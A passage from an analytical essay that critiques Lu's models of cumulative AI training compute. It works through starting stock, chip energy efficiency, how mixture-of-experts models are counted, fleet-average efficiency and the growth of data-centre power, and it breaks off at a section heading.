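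The starting stock and the annual throughput it is divided by have to cover the same machines and use the same assumptions. Grok 4 was trained on Colossus, which with 200,000 chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. Dividing Grok 4's compute by this throughput gives an h of 0.2 years, which implies past growth of almost 150 times a year. This h is too low because the stock covers one model and the throughput covers the whole site. Inconsistent utilisation assumptions can cause a smaller error of the same kind. If the forecaster assumes the same utilisation for past and present, it cancels, and h is past chip-hours divided by the chip-hours now available in a year. Dividing Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours by the hours available in a year on the facility's 64,000 H100s would give an h of 0.44 years instead of 0.63.

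### When h disagrees with the forecast

A forecaster who has measured h may expect future growth at a rate r that differs from 1/h. The formula still works, but C(t) is no longer a pure exponential. Its continuous growth rate starts at 1/h and gradually approaches r.

Suppose throughput at the 100 MW facility grows by a factor of only 1.41 a year from now on. The cumulative total then grows by a factor of 2.9 in the first year, 1.9 in the second and 1.7 in the third. Growth in throughput drops only once, at the start, but growth in the total slows over several years because the starting stock is so small compared with what the facility now adds.

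The forecaster may intend such a break, for example if a power shortage is about to hold back new facilities. If not, the break probably comes from an error in C₀ or E₀P₀, or a mismatch between them.

Lu sets h to one year by convention in his 2025 paper. He reasons that developing a model takes a year or more even when the training run lasts only a few months, and that a year also suits budgets and hardware purchases. He uses a yearly average of 3.5 MW for Meta's run, so the whole run equals one year at that power by definition. If Meta had kept the cluster running at 16 MW, the peak Lu gives for the run, throughput would have been 4.6 times as high and h only 0.22 years. Lu says a baseline of weeks or months would give the same shape of curve, but changing h while keeping throughput fixed changes how soon the total reaches a given multiple of C₀. He keeps the convention in 2026, setting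 C₀ equal to E₀P₀ with time measured in years.

With h at one year, throughput continues its past trend only if it grows 2.72 times a year, doubling every 8.3 months. Lu's scenario in which efficiency doubles every two years therefore starts with a sharp slowdown, because throughput then grows only 1.41 times a year. Cumulative compute takes 20.0 years to reach 3,000 times its starting level. If throughput had always grown that slowly, h would be 2.9 years and the wait would be 23.1 years. If efficiency doubles every six months, growth speeds up at the start, and the wait is 6.0 years with h at one year, or 5.8 years if throughput had always grown at the faster rate. Using a single h for every scenario is reasonable because they all share one past, but one year is still only an assumption about that past.

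### Fixed targets and multiples of the stock

The target in a forecast can be a fixed amount of compute, such as 10²⁸ FLOP, or a multiple of the starting stock, C₀. A larger C₀ reduces the compute still needed to reach a fixed amount but increases the compute needed to reach a given multiple.

For the 100 MW facility, 10²⁸ FLOP is 20 times a stock of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so both targets initially give the same date. The table shows what happens if the forecaster learns that the stock was 10²⁷ FLOP but the measured present throughput is unchanged.

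| Future growth of throughput | Original estimate | Larger stock, target 10²⁸ FLOP | Larger stock, target 20 × C₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 years | 11.4 years | 24.1 years |
| 1.41 times a year | 4.8 years | 4.6 years | 6.5 years |
| 4.8 times a year | 1.9 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |

The correction brings forward the date of reaching a fixed target by roughly the time that the machines in use on that date would need to perform the extra 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If throughput has been growing by a factor of 4.8 a year, that is about twelve days. A forecaster whose fixed target is far above C₀ can therefore use a very rough estimate of the stock and concentrate on efficiency and power.

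If the target is a multiple of the starting stock, doubling the stock also doubles the number of operations still to perform. This doubles the wait if throughput is constant. If throughput grows exponentially and the multiple is large, it lengthens the wait by about one doubling time of throughput, here around five months.

Relative targets are common because scaling laws are easiest to use as ratios. Lu reads these laws as predicting how much loss falls when compute rises by some factor, without tying a particular amount of compute to a universal level of ability. If the target is a multiple of the compute behind today's model, an error in that figure changes the target. This happens even when only a recent window of operations is counted, as the previous section recommended, and the old operations soon drop out of the total.

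### Lu's sensitivity test

Lu tests how much his convention matters by setting h to 1 + τ years and varying τ. For efficiency that doubles every six months (γ = 2), he reports that raising τ from 0 to 1, which doubles h, increases the time to reach his target from 5.06 to about 5.78 years. The exact formula gives 5.56 years, because his target is a multiple of C₀ and doubling h therefore adds one doubling time, or half a year.

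The extra 0.22 years come from extending a straight line too far. Near τ = 0, each year added to h moves the date by 1/(γ ln 2) years, which is 0.72 when γ is 2, so the line gives 5.06 + 0.72 = 5.78. But the date depends on the logarithm of h, so the slope falls as h grows, reaching 0.36 when h is two years. The line's error is much larger in the other direction. At τ = −1 the starting stock and any multiple of it are zero, so the exact date is zero, while the line gives 4.3 years.

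The 5.06-year figure is also for an easier target than Lu's usual one. In that time, compute reaches about 803 times its starting level, which lowers loss by 27% with his exponent of 0.048. His main example requires a 32% reduction in loss, which takes 6.0 years, or 6.5 with h doubled.

Lu's broader finding that h matters less when efficiency improves quickly still holds after these corrections. Doubling h delays a large relative target by half a year if efficiency doubles every six months, and by two years if efficiency doubles every two years.

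## Estimating efficiency and how fast it improves

In Lu's main example, changing the doubling rate can move the date by more than a decade, so this rate deserves much more care than the starting stock. A forecaster choosing the rate first has to decide what efficiency includes, because some rates people quote for AI as a whole are far faster than the rate at which chips have improved.

### From the chip to the electricity meter

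For a facility with one kind of chip,

E = (H / W) · U / (S · PUE).

H is the chip's peak speed, W is its rated power and U is its utilisation. S accounts for the power used by the rest of the server and the network, and PUE is the site's power usage effectiveness. For the H100 facility, H = 989 TFLOP/s, W = 700 W, U = 40%, S = 2.03 and PUE = 1.10, which gives 2.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/J.

H depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data movement, so a chip can process more of them with the same electricity. Nvidia lists the H100's 8-bit peak as 1,979 TFLOP/s, twice its 16-bit peak. Utilisation also depends on the format, so 400 TFLOP/s is 40% of the 16-bit peak but 20% of the 8-bit peak. A forecaster who combines the 8-bit peak with a utilisation measured against the 16-bit peak gets an E twice as high as it should be. If a developer reports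 the speed its chips achieved, using that speed directly is safer than estimating H and U.

Even the achieved speed depends slightly on how one counts operations. Nvidia's benchmark guide lists 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for training Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model on one 8,192-token sequence. The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives 1.99 × 10¹⁶, because it omits the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the sequence. The same run therefore appears 9% more efficient under Nvidia's count.

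An 8-bit operation is also less precise than a 16-bit one, so counting them as equal makes sense only if the model learns equally well with both. The best evidence comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which used 8-bit arithmetic for most of the multiplications in a very large model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the developer kept the most sensitive parts of the network in longer formats and scaled small blocks of numbers separately, so that one extreme value would not reduce the precision of the rest. It tested the method on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens, and the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit arithmetic. With Lu's scaling exponent of 0.048, a loss 0.25% higher is equivalent to training with about 5% less compute, which is small next to a possible doubling of speed.

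For newer chips, Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, lists about 4 × 10¹² operations per joule for the B200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, in 16-bit arithmetic. This is a "sparse" peak, which assumes that half the numbers in a matrix are zeros that the chip can skip. Training doesn't normally meet that condition, and without it the peak is half as high, or 2 × 10¹² FLOP/J. If a B200 facility had the same utilisation and overheads as the H100 one, its efficiency would be

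2 × 10¹² × 0.40 / (2.03 × 1.10) ≈ 3.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/J.

Sharma himself adopts 10¹² FLOP/J as a round figure for 2026, nearly three times as much. This is too high for a 16-bit training run because it covers AI work in general, including answering users' questions with shorter number formats. He is more pessimistic about cooling, giving a typical PUE of 1.2 to 1.5 for data centres. A PUE of 1.5 instead of 1.10 would lower efficiency by 27%.

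### How fast new chips improve

Epoch AI estimates that the chips in large training runs have become 1.41 times as fast each year since 2018. The estimate is fairly precise, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 1.36 and 1.48, but using data from 2017 onwards raises it to 1.6.

But this is growth in speed per chip, and chips have also come to use more power. The H100 uses 700 W, while Sharma gives about 1,000 W for the B200 and 1,800 to 2,300 W for its successor, the R200, part of the Rubin generation, which entered production in 2026. At peak 16-bit speed, the B200 performs only about 1.4 times as many operations per joule as the H100. The H100 came out in 2022 and the B200 in 2024, so efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.2 a year.

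The step from the B200 to the R200 is harder to judge. Sharma's table lists the R200 at 2.5 × 10¹³ four-bit operations per joule, down from 4 × 10¹³ for the B200. He attributes the decline to the R200's higher power rating and argues that the real gains come from faster memory and networking. But the B200 figures look doubtful, because the 8-bit figure is five times the 16-bit figure, while Sharma writes that each halving of precision improves efficiency by a factor of two to four. On the H100, halving the precision exactly doubles the peak. If the same is true of the B200, its 4-bit peak would be about 1.6 × 10¹³ operations per joule, and efficiency would improve by a factor of about 1.25 a year from the B200 to the R200.

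Both comparisons suggest that efficiency in a fixed number format has grown more slowly than the 1.41 times a year that Epoch AI found for speed, but two pairs of chips are too few to establish a trend, and both comparisons rely on rounded vendor figures from a single author. Utilisation may have added another factor of 1.1 a year, which would bring the total to about 1.3. It seems reasonable to assume that the operations a facility with the newest chips can execute per joule grow by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 a year. In Lu's terms, that is a γ of 0.26 to 0.49, at or below the slowest improvement he considers. Each move to a shorter number format gives a developer an additional one-time gain.

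### What Lu includes in efficiency

Lu's E rises faster because it includes more. In his 2026 paper, Lu divides it into four factors:

E ≈ E(silicon) · E(numerical) · E(architectural) · E(systems).

The silicon factor covers the energy used by the chip's circuits and memory. The numerical factor covers shorter number formats, and the systems factor covers software, communication, scheduling and utilisation. The architectural factor covers changes to the neural network that reduce the arithmetic it needs, such as using a mixture of experts. Lu describes this division as heuristic because the factors affect one another.

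Better chips, shorter number formats and better software all let a facility perform more operations per joule. A mixture of experts instead omits some operations, but Lu still counts them in logical compute. With this factor included in E, the integral gives the number of operations the chips would have performed if every token had passed through every parameter, which is more than they actually performed.

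Either unit can work in the formula if the starting stock and the target use it too. For a dense model such as Meta's, the two counts are the same. For DeepSeek-V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, the logical count is 18 times the physical count. A forecaster who took C₀ from a published physical estimate for this model and E from Lu's definition would be wrong by that factor in one of the two terms.

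### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3, counted again

Lu's claim that DeepSeek-V3 is 17 times as efficient as Meta's Llama model shows how much the choice of unit matters, but the inputs to his comparison need replacing first. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 15.6 trillion training tokens for Meta's model, nearly eight times the figure in Lu's table. Microsoft's catalogue page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, which reproduces Meta's data on its models, gives 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s. DeepSeek reports 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips.

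| | Llama 3 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in total | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million | 2.788 million |
| FLOP, counting all parameters | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| FLOP, counting those used | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Speed per chip, counting all parameters | 341 TFLOP/s | 5,940 TFLOP/s |
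| Speed per chip, counting those used | 341 TFLOP/s | 327 TFLOP/s |

Counting all parameters makes DeepSeek-V3 17 times as efficient per chip-hour as Llama. Lu also multiplies DeepSeek's hours by 0.8 to convert them to H100-hours, which raises the ratio to 22. His published figure of 17 is close to these results only because two mistakes nearly cancel. The logical compute totals in his table are off by a factor of 100,000 for DeepSeek-V3 and a million for Llama because the units are wrong, which makes DeepSeek-V3 look ten times less efficient. His token count for Llama is too low, which makes DeepSeek-V3 look 7.8 times more efficient. Correcting only the units would have raised his ratio to 170.

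DeepSeek's advantage over Meta disappears if we count only the parameters that each token uses. DeepSeek's chips each averaged 327 trillion operations a second, and Meta's each averaged 341 trillion. Excluding the chip hours DeepSeek spent after its main training run raises its average to 343 trillion. DeepSeek used about one eleventh of Meta's chip time because its model needed about one eleventh as many operations.

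DeepSeek used the 8-bit format, which doubles the peak speed of its chips, but it achieved only 17% of that peak. Meta achieved 35% of the 16-bit peak over its whole run. The mixture of experts is probably a large part of the reason. DeepSeek spread the experts over many machines, and sending tokens between them took about as long as the computation itself. Its engineers wrote software to do both at once, and set aside 20 of each chip's processing units for communication alone. Lu's factors don't simply multiply, partly because the mixture of experts saved many operations but made the remaining ones harder to perform quickly.

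The table's speed of 5,940 TFLOP/s is three times the 8-bit peak of an H100. No chip performed those operations, so the figure can't be a hardware speed. Lu (2026) suggests that engineers already use something close to logical compute when they calculate utilisation. Under that interpretation, DeepSeek-V3's utilisation is 300% of the 8-bit peak, or 600% of the 16-bit peak.

### Whether to count unused parameters

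Lu argues for counting the operations that a mixture of experts skips. Engineers usually try to match a dense model's loss at lower cost, so a successful mixture of experts should appear as higher efficiency. Counting only the executed operations would make the model look smaller, and each engineering advance would change the definition of compute instead of raising efficiency. Lu also writes that the unused parameters still give the model capacity, and that the exponent κ stays the same whatever the architecture or number format.

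This works if a mixture of experts reaches the same loss as a dense model with the same total number of parameters. DeepSeek's test of 8-bit training supports the equivalent assumption about number formats, but DeepSeek reports no comparison with a dense model of 671 billion parameters. The argument that κ is unchanged doesn't settle this, because Lu derives κ from the exponents for parameters and data, and whether those are the same for dense and sparse models also needs testing. Even if κ is the same, a sparse model could need several times as much logical compute to reach a given loss.

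Other researchers count the executed operations. Epoch AI does this in its database, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does too. One model in the paper's comparison, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, uses 13 billion per token, and trained on 17 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Lu's method would give 4.1 × 10²⁵, more than for Meta's Llama, although Trinity Large needed only about a thirtieth as many operations as Llama. If logical compute were the right input for a scaling law, Trinity Large should have a slightly lower loss than Llama when trained on comparable data. Lu doesn't test any such prediction.

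Under Lu's definition, adding parameters can also raise efficiency even if they do nothing. Suppose a developer doubles the number of experts but sends each token through the same number as before. Logical compute nearly doubles, while the amount of arithmetic hardly changes. Under Lu's equations, efficiency would almost double and the predicted loss would fall by about 3%, however little the new experts contributed.

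On the other hand, counting only executed operations misses something. It gives DeepSeek-V3 less than a tenth of Llama's compute, which would imply a loss about 12% higher if the same scaling law held for both. Yet on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, DeepSeek reports 59.1 for its model and Meta reports 51.1 for Llama. The architecture isn't the only reason, since DeepSeek-V3 also benefited from newer training methods and distillation, and the two developers may have tested their models differently. But if the models are about equally capable, DeepSeek needed roughly 11 times fewer chip-hours. That factor of 11 is more useful than 1 or 17 because it doesn't depend on how anyone counts unused parameters.

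A gain like the one from a mixture of experts fits best in the link between compute and performance, as part of effective compute along with other algorithmic progress. E then remains a physical quantity that a forecaster can check against a data sheet and an electricity meter.

### Lu's calibrations

In his 2026 paper, Lu converts an improvement by a factor R over Δt years into a doubling rate with

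γ = log₂ R / Δt.

He applies this to two published trends. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, which gives a γ of 0.75. Stanford University's annual AI Index report found that the price of using a model with GPT-3.5's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, which gives a γ of 4.1.

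Lu warns that these figures are not comparable. They also don't measure training operations per joule, whether physical or logical. Hernandez and Brown measured how many operations it takes to reach a fixed performance. When better algorithms reduce that number, a developer needs less compute, but its chips don't perform any more operations per joule. Even Lu's logical compute doesn't capture the gain, because it depends only on the number of parameters and tokens. In his equations, this progress belongs in the scaling law, where it lowers the loss for a given C.

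The price of using a model is an even worse measure of training efficiency. It can fall because a smaller model reaches the same score, because providers accept lower profits or because they serve more users on each chip. It can also fall because developers spend more on training. Meta trained its smaller Llama models for much longer than was optimal for their training budgets so that they would perform better for the same cost of use. A forecaster who used the resulting fall in prices to measure training efficiency would mistake a decrease for an increase.

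Lu's first paper has a third figure, Nvidia's claim that the energy efficiency of AI inference (running a trained model) improved 45,000-fold in eight years. This figure at least concerns energy, and it implies a γ of 1.9, close to the rate of 2 behind Lu's six-year forecast. But it comes from a vendor and covers inference, where developers can use shorter number formats more freely than in training.

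Here is how long a developer would need to reach 3,000 times its starting compute at each of these rates, if power stays constant and the starting stock equals one year of throughput:

| What improved | Factor per year | γ | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per joule, H100 to B200 | 1.2 | 0.26 | 35 years |
| Speed of chips in large training runs | 1.41 | 0.50 | 20 years |
| Compute needed to match AlexNet | 1.7 | 0.75 | 14 years |
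| Energy efficiency of inference | 3.8 | 1.9 | 6 years |
| Price of GPT-3.5-level performance | 17 | 4.1 | 3 years |

Only the first row measures training operations per joule, and even that row uses peak figures. Forecasts based on the other rows can still be right about performance, because algorithms do improve, but adding algorithmic progress again when converting compute into performance would count it twice.

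### New chips don't upgrade old ones

So far, E has been the efficiency of a facility that uses only the latest chips. But most developers own several generations, and releasing a better chip doesn't make the installed ones more efficient. If the 100 MW facility adds another 100 MW of chips that are 1.4 times as efficient as its H100s, its throughput rises from 2.5 × 10¹⁹ to 6.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. A forecast that applied the new efficiency to all 200 MW would give 7.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 17% too high.

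The same calculation works for a fleet that is always buying and retiring chips. Let total power grow at a continuous rate p, let a fraction δ of the installed power retire each year, and let the efficiency of new chips grow at a rate a. To achieve this growth and also replace what retires, the owner has to install new chips at a rate of (p + δ)P. Of the power in use today, chips between u and u + du years old account for a share of

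(p + δ) · e^(−(p + δ)u) du,

because the fleet was smaller when the owner bought them and some have since retired. Their efficiency is e^(−au) times that of the newest chips. Multiplying the two and adding up over all ages gives

average efficiency / newest efficiency = (p + δ) / (p + δ + a).

If a fifth of the chips retire each year (δ = 0.2) and new chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year (a = ln 1.4 = 0.336), average efficiency is 73% of the newest chip's when power doubles every year. When power is constant, it is 37%, because the average chip is five years old rather than 13 months. If new chips improve by a factor of only 1.2 a year, average efficiency is 83% of the newest chip's when power doubles every year and 52% when power is constant.

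The assumption about retirement also affects the average, especially when power is constant. Under the formula, some chips retire early and others stay for decades. If every chip lasted exactly five years, the average would be 48% instead of 37% at constant power, and 69% instead of 73% with power doubling.

As long as p, δ and a stay the same, the fleet's efficiency grows as fast as that of new chips, but from a lower level. When power stops growing, the owner buys only enough chips to replace the ones that retire, so most of the fleet stays as it is. With the original inputs, the efficiency of a fleet that had been doubling its power every year would rise by 12% in the first year after growth stopped and 19% in the second, compared with 40% a year before. After five years, the fleet would be 2.9 times as efficient as when growth stopped, while new chips would be 5.4 times as efficient.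 Slower growth in power therefore also slows growth in efficiency, which a forecast that treats the two as independent will miss.

The source of efficiency gains matters a great deal for Lu's model, which combines constant power with rapidly rising efficiency. If better chips alone doubled efficiency every six months, a fleet with constant power and a fifth of its chips retiring each year would average only 13% of the newest chip's efficiency. Owners can install better software on old chips at once, however. Shorter number formats fall between the two, since a chip gains speed from a format only if it has circuits for it.

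The fleet average is the right efficiency for a forecast that adds up all of a developer's runs. A single large run can use the developer's best chips, so its efficiency may be closer to the newest chip's, though it is unlikely to equal it. In the 95 runs that *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* covered, the average chip was two and a half years out of date. If chip efficiency improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, a chip that old has 43% of the newest chip's efficiency.

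### How far efficiency can rise

Some of the terms in E have clear limits. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, and the overheads S and PUE can't fall below one. Reaching all three limits would make the H100 facility 5.6 times as efficient. If utilisation kept growing by a factor of 1.1 a year from 40%, it would reach 100% in under ten years. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic might improve efficiency by another factor of four, if training works equally well and each halving of precision doubles the speed.

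These limits are a problem for Lu's faster scenario, in which efficiency rises about 4,200-fold in six years. Perfect utilisation and no overheads, which are impossible in practice, would supply a factor of 22 when combined with 4-bit training. Chips that improve by 1.4 times a year would supply another 7.5. Architecture would have to provide the remaining factor of 25, or 62 if chips improve by only 1.2 times a year. The parameter count of DeepSeek-V3 gives a factor of 18 by Lu's definition, so even the lower requirement would take an even sparser model. The slower scenario needs a rise of about 1,000-fold in 20 years, and chips that improved by 1.4 times a year could supply nearly all of it.

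Physics sets a much more distant limit on conventional computing. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this allows at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. As Sharma points out, a floating-point operation changes many individual bits, so the limit in FLOP/J is much lower. If each operation erases a thousand bits, the limit is 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/J, or 1.4 million times the efficiency of the H100 facility. Efficiency would take 42 years to rise that far if it grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, or ten years if it doubled every six months.

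Real chips will probably stop improving well before that, because they also use energy to move data and charge wires. The human brain gives a rough idea of what a physical system can achieve. Sharma estimates the brain's efficiency at 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, depending on which events in a neuron count as operations. That is 200 to 20,000 times the efficiency of the H100 facility. At 1.4 times a year, hardware would reach the low end of that range in about 16 years and the high end in about 29.

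## Projecting the power devoted to training

Throughput is hardware efficiency multiplied by power, P(t). Published power figures describe whole data centres or companies. For example, OpenAI has disclosed the capacity of the data centres it rents, which according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) rose from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later, and had reached 1.9 GW when 2025 ended. Some of that capacity was used to answer users' questions, some was used to run experiments, and some was idle. To get P(t), the forecaster subtracts any power that the chosen compute total excludes.

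### From capacity to training power

A site's capacity can mean its IT power, which covers only the computing equipment, or its facility power, which also includes cooling and conversion losses and is typically about 1.3 times as high, by Epoch AI's estimate. The H100 facility's efficiency of 2.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule counts all the energy entering the site, so it is multiplied by facility power. A forecaster who has only IT power would raise the efficiency by 10%, because the H100 figure assumes a 10% overhead.

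Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. Applying this whole reduction to the H100 facility would count part of it twice, because the facility's efficiency is based on rated power and so already allows for chips that draw less than their rating while they work. The forecaster still has to subtract the hours in which no useful training happens, which were just under a tenth of the total in Meta's Llama run.

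Both corrections are small next to the division of compute among uses.

### How developers divide their compute

The best-documented case is OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Press reports collected by Epoch AI gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute spread over several years. From these, Epoch AI estimates that total research and development (R&D) compute was about $5 billion. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that 9.6% of this went into the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

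The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026, which let Denain and Wu repeat the estimate. Anthropic's IPO filing gives a more recent split between R&D and serving customers, but not the share used for final training runs. The Anthropic figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) and include Anthropic's internal use of its own models.

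| Developer and period | R&D compute | Share of all compute spending | Final runs as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 74% | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | unknown | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | unknown | 12.3% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.20 billion | at least 51% | unknown |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | at least 66% | unknown |

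The final-run shares are rough. MiniMax's falls to 12.2% without its video models, whose training compute Denain and Wu could only estimate to within a factor of ten. They also warn that their figures measure spending, and that experiments probably get fewer operations per dollar because the chips sit idle more. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, a 10% share of spending would be an 18% share of operations. Spending is still the better measure for estimating P, because an hour on a rented chip costs the same whatever the chip does. Shares of spending therefore approximate shares of chip time, and so of capacity, while the difference in utilisation is counted in E.

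Applying the 2024 shares to OpenAI's 1.9 GW would give 1.4 GW for R&D and about 130 MW for final runs, averaged over a year. A forecaster should use a figure near 1.4 GW to count every operation that contributed to OpenAI's models, or 130 MW to count only the runs behind released models. The lower figure is close to the 100 MW of the example facility.

The average understates what a single run can use while it lasts. If all the chip time the company spent on final training runs in a year went into one three-month run, that run would occupy 28% of the company's capacity. In a 2024 report on the limits to scaling, Epoch AI assumed that a developer could devote as much as 80% of its capacity to a large run at the start, by timing the run to coincide with the arrival of new chips. For the recent-window count, 80% is a reasonable ceiling, but OpenAI's spending implies a share closer to 28%.

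None of these shares is fixed. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute would grow from $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Press reports put its total cloud spending in 2025 at $16 billion, so R&D's share would have fallen from 74% to 56%, while at Anthropic the share rose. Holding the share constant can therefore overestimate or underestimate growth in R&D power. If total power tripled in a year while R&D's share fell from 74% to 56%, R&D power would grow 2.3 times.

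"R&D" is also becoming a worse proxy for training. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had been doubling roughly every month. Running these agents uses the developer's chips and counts as research, but it isn't training. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted this kind of shift. Its *Compute Forecast* has the leading company in 2027 using 35% of its compute for experiments and 20% for generating synthetic data.

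### What reinforcement learning changes

In reinforcement learning, the model generates the answers it learns from, whereas pre-training uses existing text. Much of the work in a reinforcement learning run is therefore inference, which uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than pre-training does.

Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, though an appendix to the same article gives 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning. At the geometric midpoint of each range, an hour of reinforcement learning yields between a seventh and a half as many operations as an hour of pre-training. If reinforcement learning takes up half of a run's chip time, the run performs 57% to 72% of the operations that pre-training alone would perform with the same electricity.

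A single E multiplied by a single P hides this. It is safer to split the integral:

C(t) = C₀ + ∫₀ᵗ [E₁(s) P₁(s) + E₂(s) P₂(s)] ds,

with one pair for pre-training and the other for reinforcement learning. The split also keeps apart two kinds of operation that may not follow the same scaling law.

It is unclear how the division will change. GPT-5's final run was smaller, but Epoch AI expected final runs to grow again once OpenAI had worked out how to scale post-training productively. Reinforcement learning also makes it easier to move chips between training and serving, because both consist largely of generating text. P(t) may therefore fall within days of a surge in customers, which was not true of a cluster built for pre-training alone.

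### The record up to November 2026

Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. Growth since then looks somewhat faster. In March 2025 the largest supercomputer was xAI's Colossus, whose 200,000 chips need about 280 MW of IT power by the per-chip figures used earlier. By late November 2026 the largest site that Epoch AI tracked was Colossus 2, at 1,246 MW, followed by a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic (1,037 MW) and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (824 MW). Power thus grew by a factor of 4.4 from Colossus to Colossus 2 in 20 months, or 2.4 a year.

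Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, but a separate series is consistent with it. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. If the operations per joule of new chips grew 1.3 times a year, in the middle of the previous section's range, the power needed to run the record-setting sites grew about 2.5 times a year.

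Power at individual sites is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top sites is uncertain even on a single date.

Power also increases in steps. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its database, shows one Anthropic site going from 42 to 210 MW on 31 October and Abilene from 618 to 824 MW the next day. A smooth exponential is good enough for a forecast that runs for years, but a list of sites with their expected completion dates will work better for the next six months.

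Companies' total power capacity has grown faster than that of their largest sites because they also add sites. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. An OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Spending has kept pace since then. Epoch AI's *Publications* for November 2026 reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year.

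The right growth rate therefore depends on which total is being projected. Company power suits the total across all training runs. For the largest single run, the forecaster needs the power of the largest site, or of several sites if the developer can train across them. Even then, one run may not use all of a site's power, because several companies can share the site. The companies using Colossus 2, for example, include Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as well as its owner, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

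### Lu's constant power

Lu replaces this history with a single number, P₀. For Meta's Llama run, he gets 3.5 MW by averaging about 80 days at a peak of 16 MW over a year.

Averaging the power doesn't distort the total for the year, because 16 MW for 80 days and 3.5 MW for 365 days use the same energy and, at a fixed efficiency, perform the same number of operations. But Lu also carries the average forward, which is a problem because it gives Meta only enough energy for one Llama-sized run a year, however long the forecast lasts. Any further progress then has to come from efficiency.

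Lu's reason for calling constant power an upper bound, that fluctuations can only slow progress, is wrong even if total energy stays the same. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so over a period of length T

∫ E(s) P(s) ds = T · [average E × average P + cov(E, P)].

If power is constant, its covariance with efficiency is zero. Fluctuations in power that are unrelated to efficiency leave the covariance at zero on average, so they don't change the expected total. If power tends to be higher when efficiency is higher, the covariance is positive and the total exceeds Lu's bound.

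Suppose efficiency doubles every year and a developer has a fixed amount of energy to spend over two years. One unit of compute is the amount produced by a year at average power and the initial efficiency.

| Power over the two years | Compute after one year | Compute after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.44 | 4.33 |
| Rising steadily from zero to twice the average | 0.80 | 5.30 |
| Falling steadily from twice the average to zero | 2.08 | 3.36 |

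With rising power, the developer ends up with 22% more compute than Lu's bound because it uses more of its energy late, when each joule performs more operations. Constant power gives more cumulative compute than rising power until about month 20, so a developer with a modest target reaches it sooner by using more energy early. Falling power reaches such a target even sooner, so constant power isn't an upper bound either early on or at the end.

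Holding total energy fixed causes a larger error. If power also doubled every year, the wait would fall from 20 years to 7.7 in Lu's main example and from 6.0 years to 4.2 in his faster scenario. Lu concedes in his 2026 paper that progress may come partly from larger clusters or higher power budgets, but his equations leave these factors out.

However, nobody can double power every year for 7.7 years from today's level. That would multiply it by more than 200 and take OpenAI from 1.9 GW to about 400 GW, when the United States generated 477 GW on average in 2023. Constant power is much too low an assumption for the next few years, and continued doubling would require an implausible amount of power before Lu's target is in reach. A long forecast needs growth that eventually slows, and most of the disagreement between forecasters should be about when.

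### Sites and grid connections

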